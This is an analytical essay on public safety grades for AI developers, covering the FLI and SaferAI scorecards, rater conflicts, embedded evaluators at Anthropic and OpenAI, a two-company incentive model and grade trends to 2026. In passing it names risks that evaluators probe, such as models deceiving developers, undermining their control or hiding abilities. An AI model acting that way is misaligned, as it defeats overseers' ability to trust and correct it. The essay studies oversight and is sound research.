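When companies answer reporters' questions about their grades, they mostly describe their safety work and don't dispute particular findings, so their replies don't help readers judge whether the grades are accurate. After FLI's December 2025 edition, OpenAI said that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards" (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't respond. Google DeepMind described its approach as "rigorous, science-led" (Davies, 2025, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*).

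Mistral made a more substantial objection after it came last in July 2026. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral argued that businesses using these models can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard to prevent once customers have the weights. But open weights don't explain most of Mistral's result. The company could publish the framework it promised at Seoul, set up a whistleblowing policy or answer FLI's survey without changing how it releases its models.

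### The raters' own interests

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, with a score of 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in footnotes. SaferAI's criteria come from a risk management framework that its staff helped write, so a company that took SaferAI's advice would probably score well even if the marking were fair. This makes G42's rank hard to interpret, although readers can check each mark against the passages SaferAI quotes.

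FLI's interests are broader. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that he wanted something like "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. Poor grades for the whole industry strengthen the case for such regulation. Two of FLI's ten information-sharing indicators also reward companies for cooperating with FLI itself, one for endorsing the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which FLI organised, and the other for answering its survey. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, those two would make up about 3% of the overall grade.

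Axios noted that FLI's panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. One member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it chose the panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, by which it presumably means ties to the companies rather than views on policy.

A shared worry about advanced AI could make the panel too harsh on every company, but it's harder to see why it would favour Google DeepMind over Meta. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the letter grades. Kachwala notes that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was an early supporter of FLI. That makes xAI the most obvious candidate for favouritism, but FLI gave it an F.

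### What access would fix

Stein-Perlman's second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, examined the test results that companies had published to support their claims that particular models were safe. This approach can show that a company's argument is weak, but it depends on what the company chose to publish. The site was last updated on 1 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

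METR reviewed one such argument in 2026. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, because the model couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic was relying mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. A rater who read only the text of Anthropic's framework would have missed this. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, which accounted for expected changes to Anthropic's public report, and explained how the two differed.

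Reviewers who read a finished report are still looking too late to catch some risks. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model is running. Outsiders who test only the final model can't see how the company used it internally or what procedures it followed.

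In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It hoped instead that evaluators would come to understand its systems as well as it does.

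Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It published a table of the important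 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR saw far more than SaferAI, which knows only what is in a company's framework. But SaferAI's readers can check every mark, while METR's have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Even with its access, METR still had to use judgement. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

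People already disagreed about whether METR deserves that trust. A month before the placement began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

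Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison is too favorable, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The point about social ties is harder to assess. METR told readers how much Anthropic had removed, which is some evidence that it will publish things the company might prefer it didn't, but this was only its first report under the arrangement.

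OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
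- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment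 and workspace.

Transluce controls its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more worrying, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. The public could learn that the released models did well without learning that an unreleased one did badly. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over the company should at least know about such a result.

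Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. These rules could matter if an employee knows about a broken promise that nobody wrote down.

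Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the company seemed to be walking back Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

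The Future of Life Institute's panel has already considered evaluators' independence. Davies reported that the panel criticised Google DeepMind in December 2025 for relying on external evaluators that the company paid, and said Z.ai was the only company that allowed its external safety evaluations to be published uncensored. Anthropic's and OpenAI's redaction terms are less permissive than Z.ai's, but their evaluators can see things that outsiders normally can't. The institute now asks companies in its survey about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator.

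The new arrangements answer some objections to scorecards better than others. Evaluators inside a company can judge whether a safeguard works and give credit for good practice that the framework doesn't mention. They could also check whether the company is keeping its promises, as Amodei intended. But METR's first assessment was about the automation of research, and none of OpenAI's four projects is a general check on its framework. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

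It would also be hard to turn these assessments into a ranking, because METR at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI are studying different questions on different terms. If their reports are critical, the two companies could look worse than rivals that admit no outside assessors. The companies that raters know least about are unlikely to be the next to admit them, since DeepSeek and Mistral wouldn't even answer FLI's survey.

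## How could a public grade change a company's behaviour?

Raters cannot fine an AI developer or delay a model's release, so a poor grade changes a company's behaviour only if someone the company depends on reacts to it or someone inside the company uses it. This could happen in several ways, each depending on different conditions.

### From a grade to a decision

The most familiar route is reputation. Alaga and colleagues argue that many AI companies want to be seen as responsible, so they might improve their frameworks after a poor grade or because they want to lead the field. They think this is most likely if the grades are public and people see the grading as legitimate. The people who see a grade must also care about it and be able to act on it, which varies a lot between audiences.

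Recruits are in quite a strong position to act on a grade. An engineer who worries about catastrophic risk and has offers from two developers can pick the one with the better grade without giving up much, though the company will notice only if enough of the people it wants to hire share that worry. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use assessments to judge their exposure to AI-related risks, but a large investor in a private company can often ask for information that no rater has, so a public grade may add little. A regulator with the power to examine companies might start with those that have the worst grades.

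Business customers have more reason to care about a developer's grade than people who chat with a free app, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. The best evidence comes from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards developers of large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, a point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers said they took part because customers had asked how transparent they were. Others said they already shared much more with customers than with the public. Customer pressure can therefore improve a company's behaviour without raising its public grade.

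The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But Amazon, which the index puts in the same group, scored only 39 out of 100, and one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a firm focused on business customers.

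Raters can also challenge a company's excuse for withholding information by pointing to another company that publishes it. For 96 of the Index's 100 indicators in 2024, at least one developer had disclosed the relevant information, so almost all of it was possible to publish. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding other details, yet both describe how they protect their model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point for that indicator. Comparing companies this way works only if they are in similar positions. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, but a company spending far more on a frontier model could reply that IBM has less to lose by being open.

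A detailed scorecard also gives a company a list of things to fix, which helps if it wants to improve but doesn't know where to start. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent each developer its draft scores and the reasons for them. Developers clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures each, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points before publication. Some of that increase came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but the exercise shows that companies will respond to specific criticism when they only have to write a few paragraphs.

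Some people inside a company may already want the change that a rater recommends. Bommasani and colleagues expect their Index to help employees who are pushing for more transparency. Developers told them that at large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before anything could be released. A safety team can use a bad grade to help persuade them. This works only if the company has such a team and leaders who listen to it and take the rater seriously. Outsiders would rarely know that it had worked, since companies seldom explain why they changed their minds.

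Finally, lawmakers can turn a rater's criteria into rules. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers drew on the first Index for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. One of the Index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU's code of practice. Alaga and colleagues add that regulators may one day have to judge whether a framework keeps risk acceptably low, and that grading frameworks now is a way to learn how. This route requires willing lawmakers and criteria precise enough to put into law, but companies don't have to care about their grades, and the rules also bind a company's rivals.

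### A two-company example

A simple example shows why it matters to bind rivals. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that costs 3, and a rater ranks them. If only one adopts it, that developer ranks first and gains b from its better reputation, while the other loses b. If both or neither adopt it, they tie and their reputations don't change.

| | Beta adopts | Beta does not adopt |
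|---|---|---|
| **Alpha adopts** | Alpha −3, Beta −3 | Alpha b − 3, Beta −b |
| **Alpha does not adopt** | Alpha −b, Beta b − 3 | Alpha 0, Beta 0 |

If Beta doesn't adopt the safeguard, Alpha gets b − 3 by adopting it and 0 by doing nothing. If Beta does adopt it, Alpha gets −3 by adopting it too and −b by holding out. If b is more than 3, Alpha does better by adopting in both cases. The same is true of Beta, so both companies adopt.

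Now suppose that the safeguard makes a model slower or more likely to refuse requests, so that a lax company takes 2 in business from a strict one. A company that adopts the safeguard alone now gets b − 3 − 2, or b − 5, so adopting it is worthwhile only if b exceeds 5. A company that doesn't adopt it when its rival does gets 2 − b, which is better than the −3 it would get by adopting it too, unless b exceeds 5. If b is 4, the ranking would have led both companies to adopt the safeguard when no business was at stake, but neither adopts it now.

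A public grade will generally lead a company to adopt a safeguard only if the gain in reputation is worth more than the cost of the safeguard plus the business the company would lose by being stricter than its rivals. Fiercer competition increases that lost business, so the gain must be larger even if the safeguard costs the same. Companies can avoid losing that business by, for example, using competitor-contingent clauses, which let a developer relax a safeguard depending on what its rivals do.

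When the ranking succeeds, it also gives the two companies a shared interest in dismissing it. Each gives up 3, and they end up tied, as they were at the start. The public is safer, but neither company gets any credit for that, and each is 3 worse off than if neither had moved. Both would be better off if nobody paid attention to the ranking.

An absolute grade can reward both companies. Suppose that any company that adopts the safeguard gains 4 in reputation, whatever its rival does. If neither can lose business to the other, both adopt it and each ends up 1 ahead. If a company without the safeguard takes 2 in business from a rival that has it, neither adopts it. A company that adopts it alone ends up at −1, and a company that goes without it while its rival adopts it gets 2 instead of 1. But each would get 1 if both adopted the safeguard and 0 if neither did, so both have a reason to support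 a law or an agreement that binds them together. With a ranking, they would have a reason to oppose it, because joint adoption would leave each of them at −3.

FLI and SaferAI both use absolute standards, so every company could improve its grade at once. But headlines tend to mention who came first and last, so companies probably have an incentive both to raise their own grade and to outrank the others. A ranking is a weak incentive when companies are far apart. If Alpha has four safeguards and Beta has one, Beta can add a second without moving up, and Alpha can drop one and still come first.

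The example assumes that both companies value their reputations equally. If Beta doesn't care about its grade, it will never adopt the safeguard. Alpha will then expect to lose the 2 in business, so it will adopt the safeguard only if its prize exceeds 5. One indifferent company can therefore weaken a scorecard's effect on a company that does care.

### Stanford's transparency grades

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing AI has to a test of these ideas, because researchers have repeated it and worked closely with the companies. One stated aim of the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to encourage developers to share more information. The average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell almost as sharply in the third.

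| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All 14 companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers compiled six |

In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to write reports on themselves, which could include information they had never published. Every company disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs released its first model card for the model under review. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Aleph Alpha said that its own employees in Germany had labelled its data. OpenAI made only one new disclosure, about the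 difficulty of detecting text written by GPT-4, and its score rose by one point.

This is good evidence that a rater can get companies to publish information. The new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44. The other 7 points of the rise could have come from newer models, a different set of companies or public information that the researchers had missed in 2023.

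The new disclosures are weaker evidence that companies changed how they build or test models, because most described things the companies were already doing. The score for data labour, which covers the pay and conditions of the people who produce training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they didn't use outside workers. Companies also tended to pick the easier indicators. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only four published evaluations of the harm people could deliberately do with the models.

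The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine exactly as they were and made several of the others stricter. Four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, scored 21.5 on average, while the five companies that left after 2024 had averaged about 63. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the Index as a whole.

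Changes in score also varied widely among those nine companies. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven all fell. Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Stricter marking doesn't explain all of the declines, because some companies stopped disclosing information that they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI no longer named Microsoft as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Meta had published a detailed technical report on Llama 2 but did not publish one on Llama 4.

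Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, which had taken part the year before, declined. Anthropic didn't write a report either, although its staff discussed the draft scores with the researchers at length. Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive position.

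Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If that is right, a scorecard might stop the leading developers from falling far behind one another, but it wouldn't start a race to the top.

The Index also lacks a comparison group, since nobody knows what the companies would have disclosed without it. An older case in AI comes closer to having one. In 2018 researchers showed that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested those systems a year later, along with two from Amazon and Kairos that the first study had not covered. The gaps had shrunk considerably in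 the original three systems, but the gaps in the other two were about as large as those in the original three had been in 2017.

Five systems are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if public criticism had caused the improvement. The case was also easier for raters than catastrophic risk, because the researchers could measure the fault from outside, anyone could check whether a company had fixed it, and the fix improved the product for its customers.

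### Polluters under a rating

Researchers have studied the effects of ratings for much longer outside AI, and the closest parallel is the rating of companies' environmental records. KLD Research & Analytics rated companies that hadn't asked to be rated, and sold the ratings to investors who wanted to favour responsible firms. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) used a large expansion in KLD's coverage to study how more than 650 American firms behaved after KLD started rating them. This is a better design than studying volunteers, because a firm that volunteers for a rating may already be planning to improve.

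Firms that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did, and they improved most where it was cheap to do so. Chatterji and Toffel explain that a heavy polluter can often copy methods that cleaner firms already use, whereas a firm that has made the easy changes may need expensive new technology. The journal version of their paper, *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), adds that firms might also respond more if they expect to benefit more from improving.

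AI developers could make many cheap improvements. A company could clarify a vague threshold or publish a whistleblowing policy within weeks. Protecting model weights from a government's hackers, or proving that a model isn't hiding its abilities, would cost much more and may not yet be possible. If developers behave like the firms in this study, low grades should lead mostly to the cheaper improvements. The worst performers in the study also responded most strongly, and in AI that group would include companies with no framework, such as Mistral and DeepSeek.

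The ratings may also have influenced firms that KLD didn't rate. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, also used KLD's ratings and compared them with the pounds of toxic chemicals that firms released. They followed firms that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 and firms it left out. Rated firms cut their emissions whether their ratings were good or bad, and cut them further when more of their peers were rated. Some unrated firms with rated peers cut their emissions too. This is encouraging for raters of AI companies, because the field is small and FLI already covers most of the leading developers.

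KLD's ratings did not always have this effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which firms with favourable ratings then performed worse. In those cases, a good grade may have left the public worse off. In AI, this risk mainly concerns the top-rated companies, which can lower their standards and still be ahead of everyone else.

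It also matters whether the ratings measured the right thing. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns KLD listed about a firm summarised its past record fairly well and predicted slightly more pollution and rule-breaking later. The strengths it listed did not accurately predict either. A firm could therefore earn praise for something that had little to do with how much it polluted. The same doubt applies to SaferAI's marks, since nobody has yet shown that companies with higher marks have fewer dangerous incidents.

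### Restaurants and hospitals

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before it began issuing letter grades in January 1998, on standard cards for restaurant windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied hospital admissions and the inspection and tax records of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the cards from other changes.

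Hygiene grade cards displayed by restaurants appear to have raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Scores rose almost as much where displaying the card was optional, although those restaurants may have expected it to become compulsory.

Higher scores could have meant only that inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie's main evidence against this was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined this result with more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses, and found that it did not hold up. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading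 started, so illness would probably have fallen anyway. Jin and Leslie published a reply in the same issue of the journal. With the health result in dispute, the rise in scores is much weaker evidence that the kitchens got cleaner.

Even on the more favourable reading, restaurants had advantages that AI raters lack. Inspectors could walk into the kitchen, and customers saw the grade at the door and could easily eat somewhere else. Most importantly, the customers themselves risked getting sick. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, so customers have much less reason to pay for a safeguard against it.

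Jin and Leslie cite a hospital study as an example of information that may do more harm than good. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after the change. Surgeons and hospitals in the two states shifted surgery towards healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise the published death rates. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see signs of illness that the adjustment missed. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest.

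When testing a model, a developer similarly decides how hard to look for a dangerous ability, which version to examine and what to publish. If a rater marked companies down for alarming results, a company could best protect its reputation by running a weak test. FLI and SaferAI largely avoid this problem by giving credit for testing and disclosure instead of for reassuring results, though a weak test can earn that credit too.

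### Cheaper ways to earn a grade

Avoiding difficult patients is one way of gaming a rating, that is, improving the grade without improving what it is supposed to measure. In the two-company example, suppose that Alpha can reach the top of the ranking either by adopting the safeguard, for 3, or by rewording its framework, for 1. It will always reword the framework, however large the prize, because that earns the same grade for less. More publicity for the ranking would strengthen its incentive to reword the framework without making it any more likely to adopt the safeguard. The only remedy is a rater who can distinguish companies that have adopted the safeguard from those that have only reworded their frameworks.

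Transparency ratings are especially easy to game, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, because companies can publish a lot without saying anything useful. Under the Index's original rules, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The 2025 rules require developers to list the abilities they specifically tried to improve in the later stages of training. They also require a company to publish its code and prompts before it can claim that outsiders could reproduce an evaluation. Only two companies met that standard for tests of their models' abilities, and only IBM met it for tests of risk.

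If a rater never changes its criteria, companies learn how to satisfy them with little effort. But when the criteria get stricter, a fall in scores like the one in 2025 could mean either that companies got worse or that the marking got harder. Wan and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing what companies had written on the nine unchanged indicators, which showed that some disclosures had really disappeared. A rater could do the same on a larger scale by marking each company under both the old and new criteria for a year.

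Rules backed by law may make it riskier for companies to game their grades. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated*, a summary of Chatterji and Toffel's research, reports that firms in highly regulated industries were more likely to improve after a rating. Such firms have to worry about inspectors as well as their reputations, and AI developers are only beginning to face similar pressure. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law could penalise a company for failing to meet an honest, ambitious promise as well as for making a false one, so a company worried about the fine might promise less and accept a lower grade.

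## Have the grades risen since 2024?

The Future of Life Institute's grades rose from the first edition of its Index until December 2025 and have slipped since. The institute has never given a company an overall grade above C+. SaferAI changed its method after its first ratings. Its scores for the leading companies then barely moved between July 2025 and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

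In the first edition, Anthropic came top with a C and a score of 2.13, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Google DeepMind (1.55) and OpenAI each got a D+, and Meta got an F. All four had better grades by July 2025. But FLI had also cut its indicators from 42 to 33 and revised many of those it kept, so the rise is weak evidence that the companies had improved.

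The later editions are easier to compare. These are the overall scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, with those from its Future of Life Institute report of December 2025 and its Future of Life Institute report of July 2026:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
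| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

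Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, seven received lower grades and only Meta's grade rose. Their average fell from about 1.56 to 1.39. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai account for that whole drop, because Meta's rise exactly offset the falls at the other four companies.

Whether the grades have risen also depends on the starting point. Seven of eight companies scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, but of the seven that FLI graded in both July 2025 and July 2026, six scored higher the second time and only xAI scored lower. The average for those seven rose from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.64 in December, then fell to 1.47 in July 2026.

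DeepSeek's score accounts for much of this. It rose by 0.65 in December 2025 and fell by 0.55 seven months later. In July 2025 FLI had warned that it was judging Chinese companies by norms of self-governance that are less prominent in China, where the law already covers some of the same practices. In December its reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. This probably helped DeepSeek's score, but it can't be the whole explanation, because FLI gave its reviewers the same kind of background on Chinese law in 2026 and the score still fell.

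### How little a letter can mean

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is the most visible change among the leaders, but its score fell by only 0.03, one of the smallest changes. That was enough to take it from just above 2.3, the minimum for a C+, to just below. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at C. Anthropic's score could have fallen by 0.36 without its grade dropping below C+.

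FLI doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain, but if it was five, OpenAI's overall score would be an average of 30 grades, five in each of six domains. If one reviewer lowered one grade by one step, from a C+ to a C, the overall score would fall by 0.3 / 30, or 0.01. OpenAI's decline equals about three such steps, which could come from one reviewer grading slightly more harshly. That couldn't explain xAI's fall of 0.52, which would take more than 50 steps spread over 30 grades.

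FLI's 2026 report also contradicts itself on some grades. One passage gives OpenAI a C+ next to its score of 2.28, but the report's score table gives it a C. Another passage says that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, while the table shows D+ as the best grade. The table is more reliable, since a 2.28 falls short of a C+ on FLI's scale. Axios also reported a C for OpenAI, and FLI's two-page summary repeats the D+.

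Anthropic's overall score changed by only 0.01 between the last two editions, but all six of its domain grades changed. Its grades rose one step in current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, but fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment and from an A- to a B+ in information sharing.

### Grades for the frameworks alone

The safety-frameworks domain has held up better than the overall grades.

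| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |

Anthropic's grade has risen in every edition since its D+ in 2024. Google DeepMind started with a D- and reached a C+ before falling. In the latest edition, the grades of Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba Cloud rose, while those of Google DeepMind and xAI fell. With the letters converted into numbers, the eight companies averaged 1.28 in December 2025 and 1.39 in July 2026.

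Most of that increase comes from Alibaba Cloud, which has never published a framework. The Future of Life Institute says reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Without Alibaba Cloud, the average barely rises, from 1.46 to 1.49.

Anthropic's B- is harder to interpret because it came a few months after the company replaced its policy with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel gave Anthropic a higher grade in this domain than before. Reviewers still thought its framework was the most detailed of the nine companies' and credited it with outside reviews of its risk reports. They may have decided that these strengths outweighed the lost promise. The increase could also be tiny, since FLI seems to round down and doesn't publish the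 averages for each domain.

Google DeepMind's grade rose from a D+ in July 2025 to a C in July 2026, perhaps partly because the panel switched from SaferAI's grades to its own. SaferAI gave DeepMind's framework 20% both in July 2025 and in its later study.

### What changed besides the companies

FLI added two indicators for the 2026 edition, one on serious safety incidents and the other on military use. It would be natural to blame them for the lower scores, but both belong to current harms, and grades there went up slightly. These are the averages for the eight companies in each domain, again calculated from the published letters:

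| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.70 | 1.11 | −0.59 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.50 | 1.09 | −0.41 |
| Information sharing | 2.01 | 1.71 | −0.30 |
| Current harms | 1.36 | 1.44 | +0.08 |
| Existential safety | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.07 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.28 | 1.39 | +0.11 |

The letter grades are rough, but the six changes average to a fall of 0.17, close to the 0.16 fall in FLI's exact scores. The whole decline came from three domains whose indicators had not changed. Either the companies did less or disclosed less in those areas, or the reviewers graded more strictly.

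An earlier reshuffle is more suspicious. In July 2025 lobbying on AI safety rules was one of five governance indicators. By December FLI had renamed it policy engagement and moved it to information sharing, where it was one of ten. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, that halved its effect on the overall grade, which would help companies that fight regulation and hurt those that support it. The governance grades changed in the direction this would predict. OpenAI's rose from C- to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D to C-, and in the December report FLI told both companies to lobby less against state laws on AI safety. Anthropic, which FLI praised for supporting such laws, dropped from A- to B-. Other events in those months may also have affected the grades, including OpenAI's change of corporate structure. OpenAI's improvement in governance added about 0.1 to its overall score, or half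 of its total gain in that edition, and some of that may have come from FLI moving the lobbying indicator.

The panel has changed as well. Six experts graded the July 2025 edition, eight graded the December edition and seven graded the 2026 edition. Between the last two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left and Robert Trager joined, so six of the current seven had graded before. FLI fairly describes the panel as largely unchanged, but small changes in a small panel can still affect the scores. Suppose again that five people grade each domain, and that a grader who would have given a company Cs throughout is replaced by one who gives it Ds on the same evidence. The company's score would fall by 0.2, which is more than the fall in the average for all eight companies.

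FLI could largely remove this problem by publishing a second average of grades from only the reviewers who took part in both editions. It would not have to reveal anyone's individual grades.

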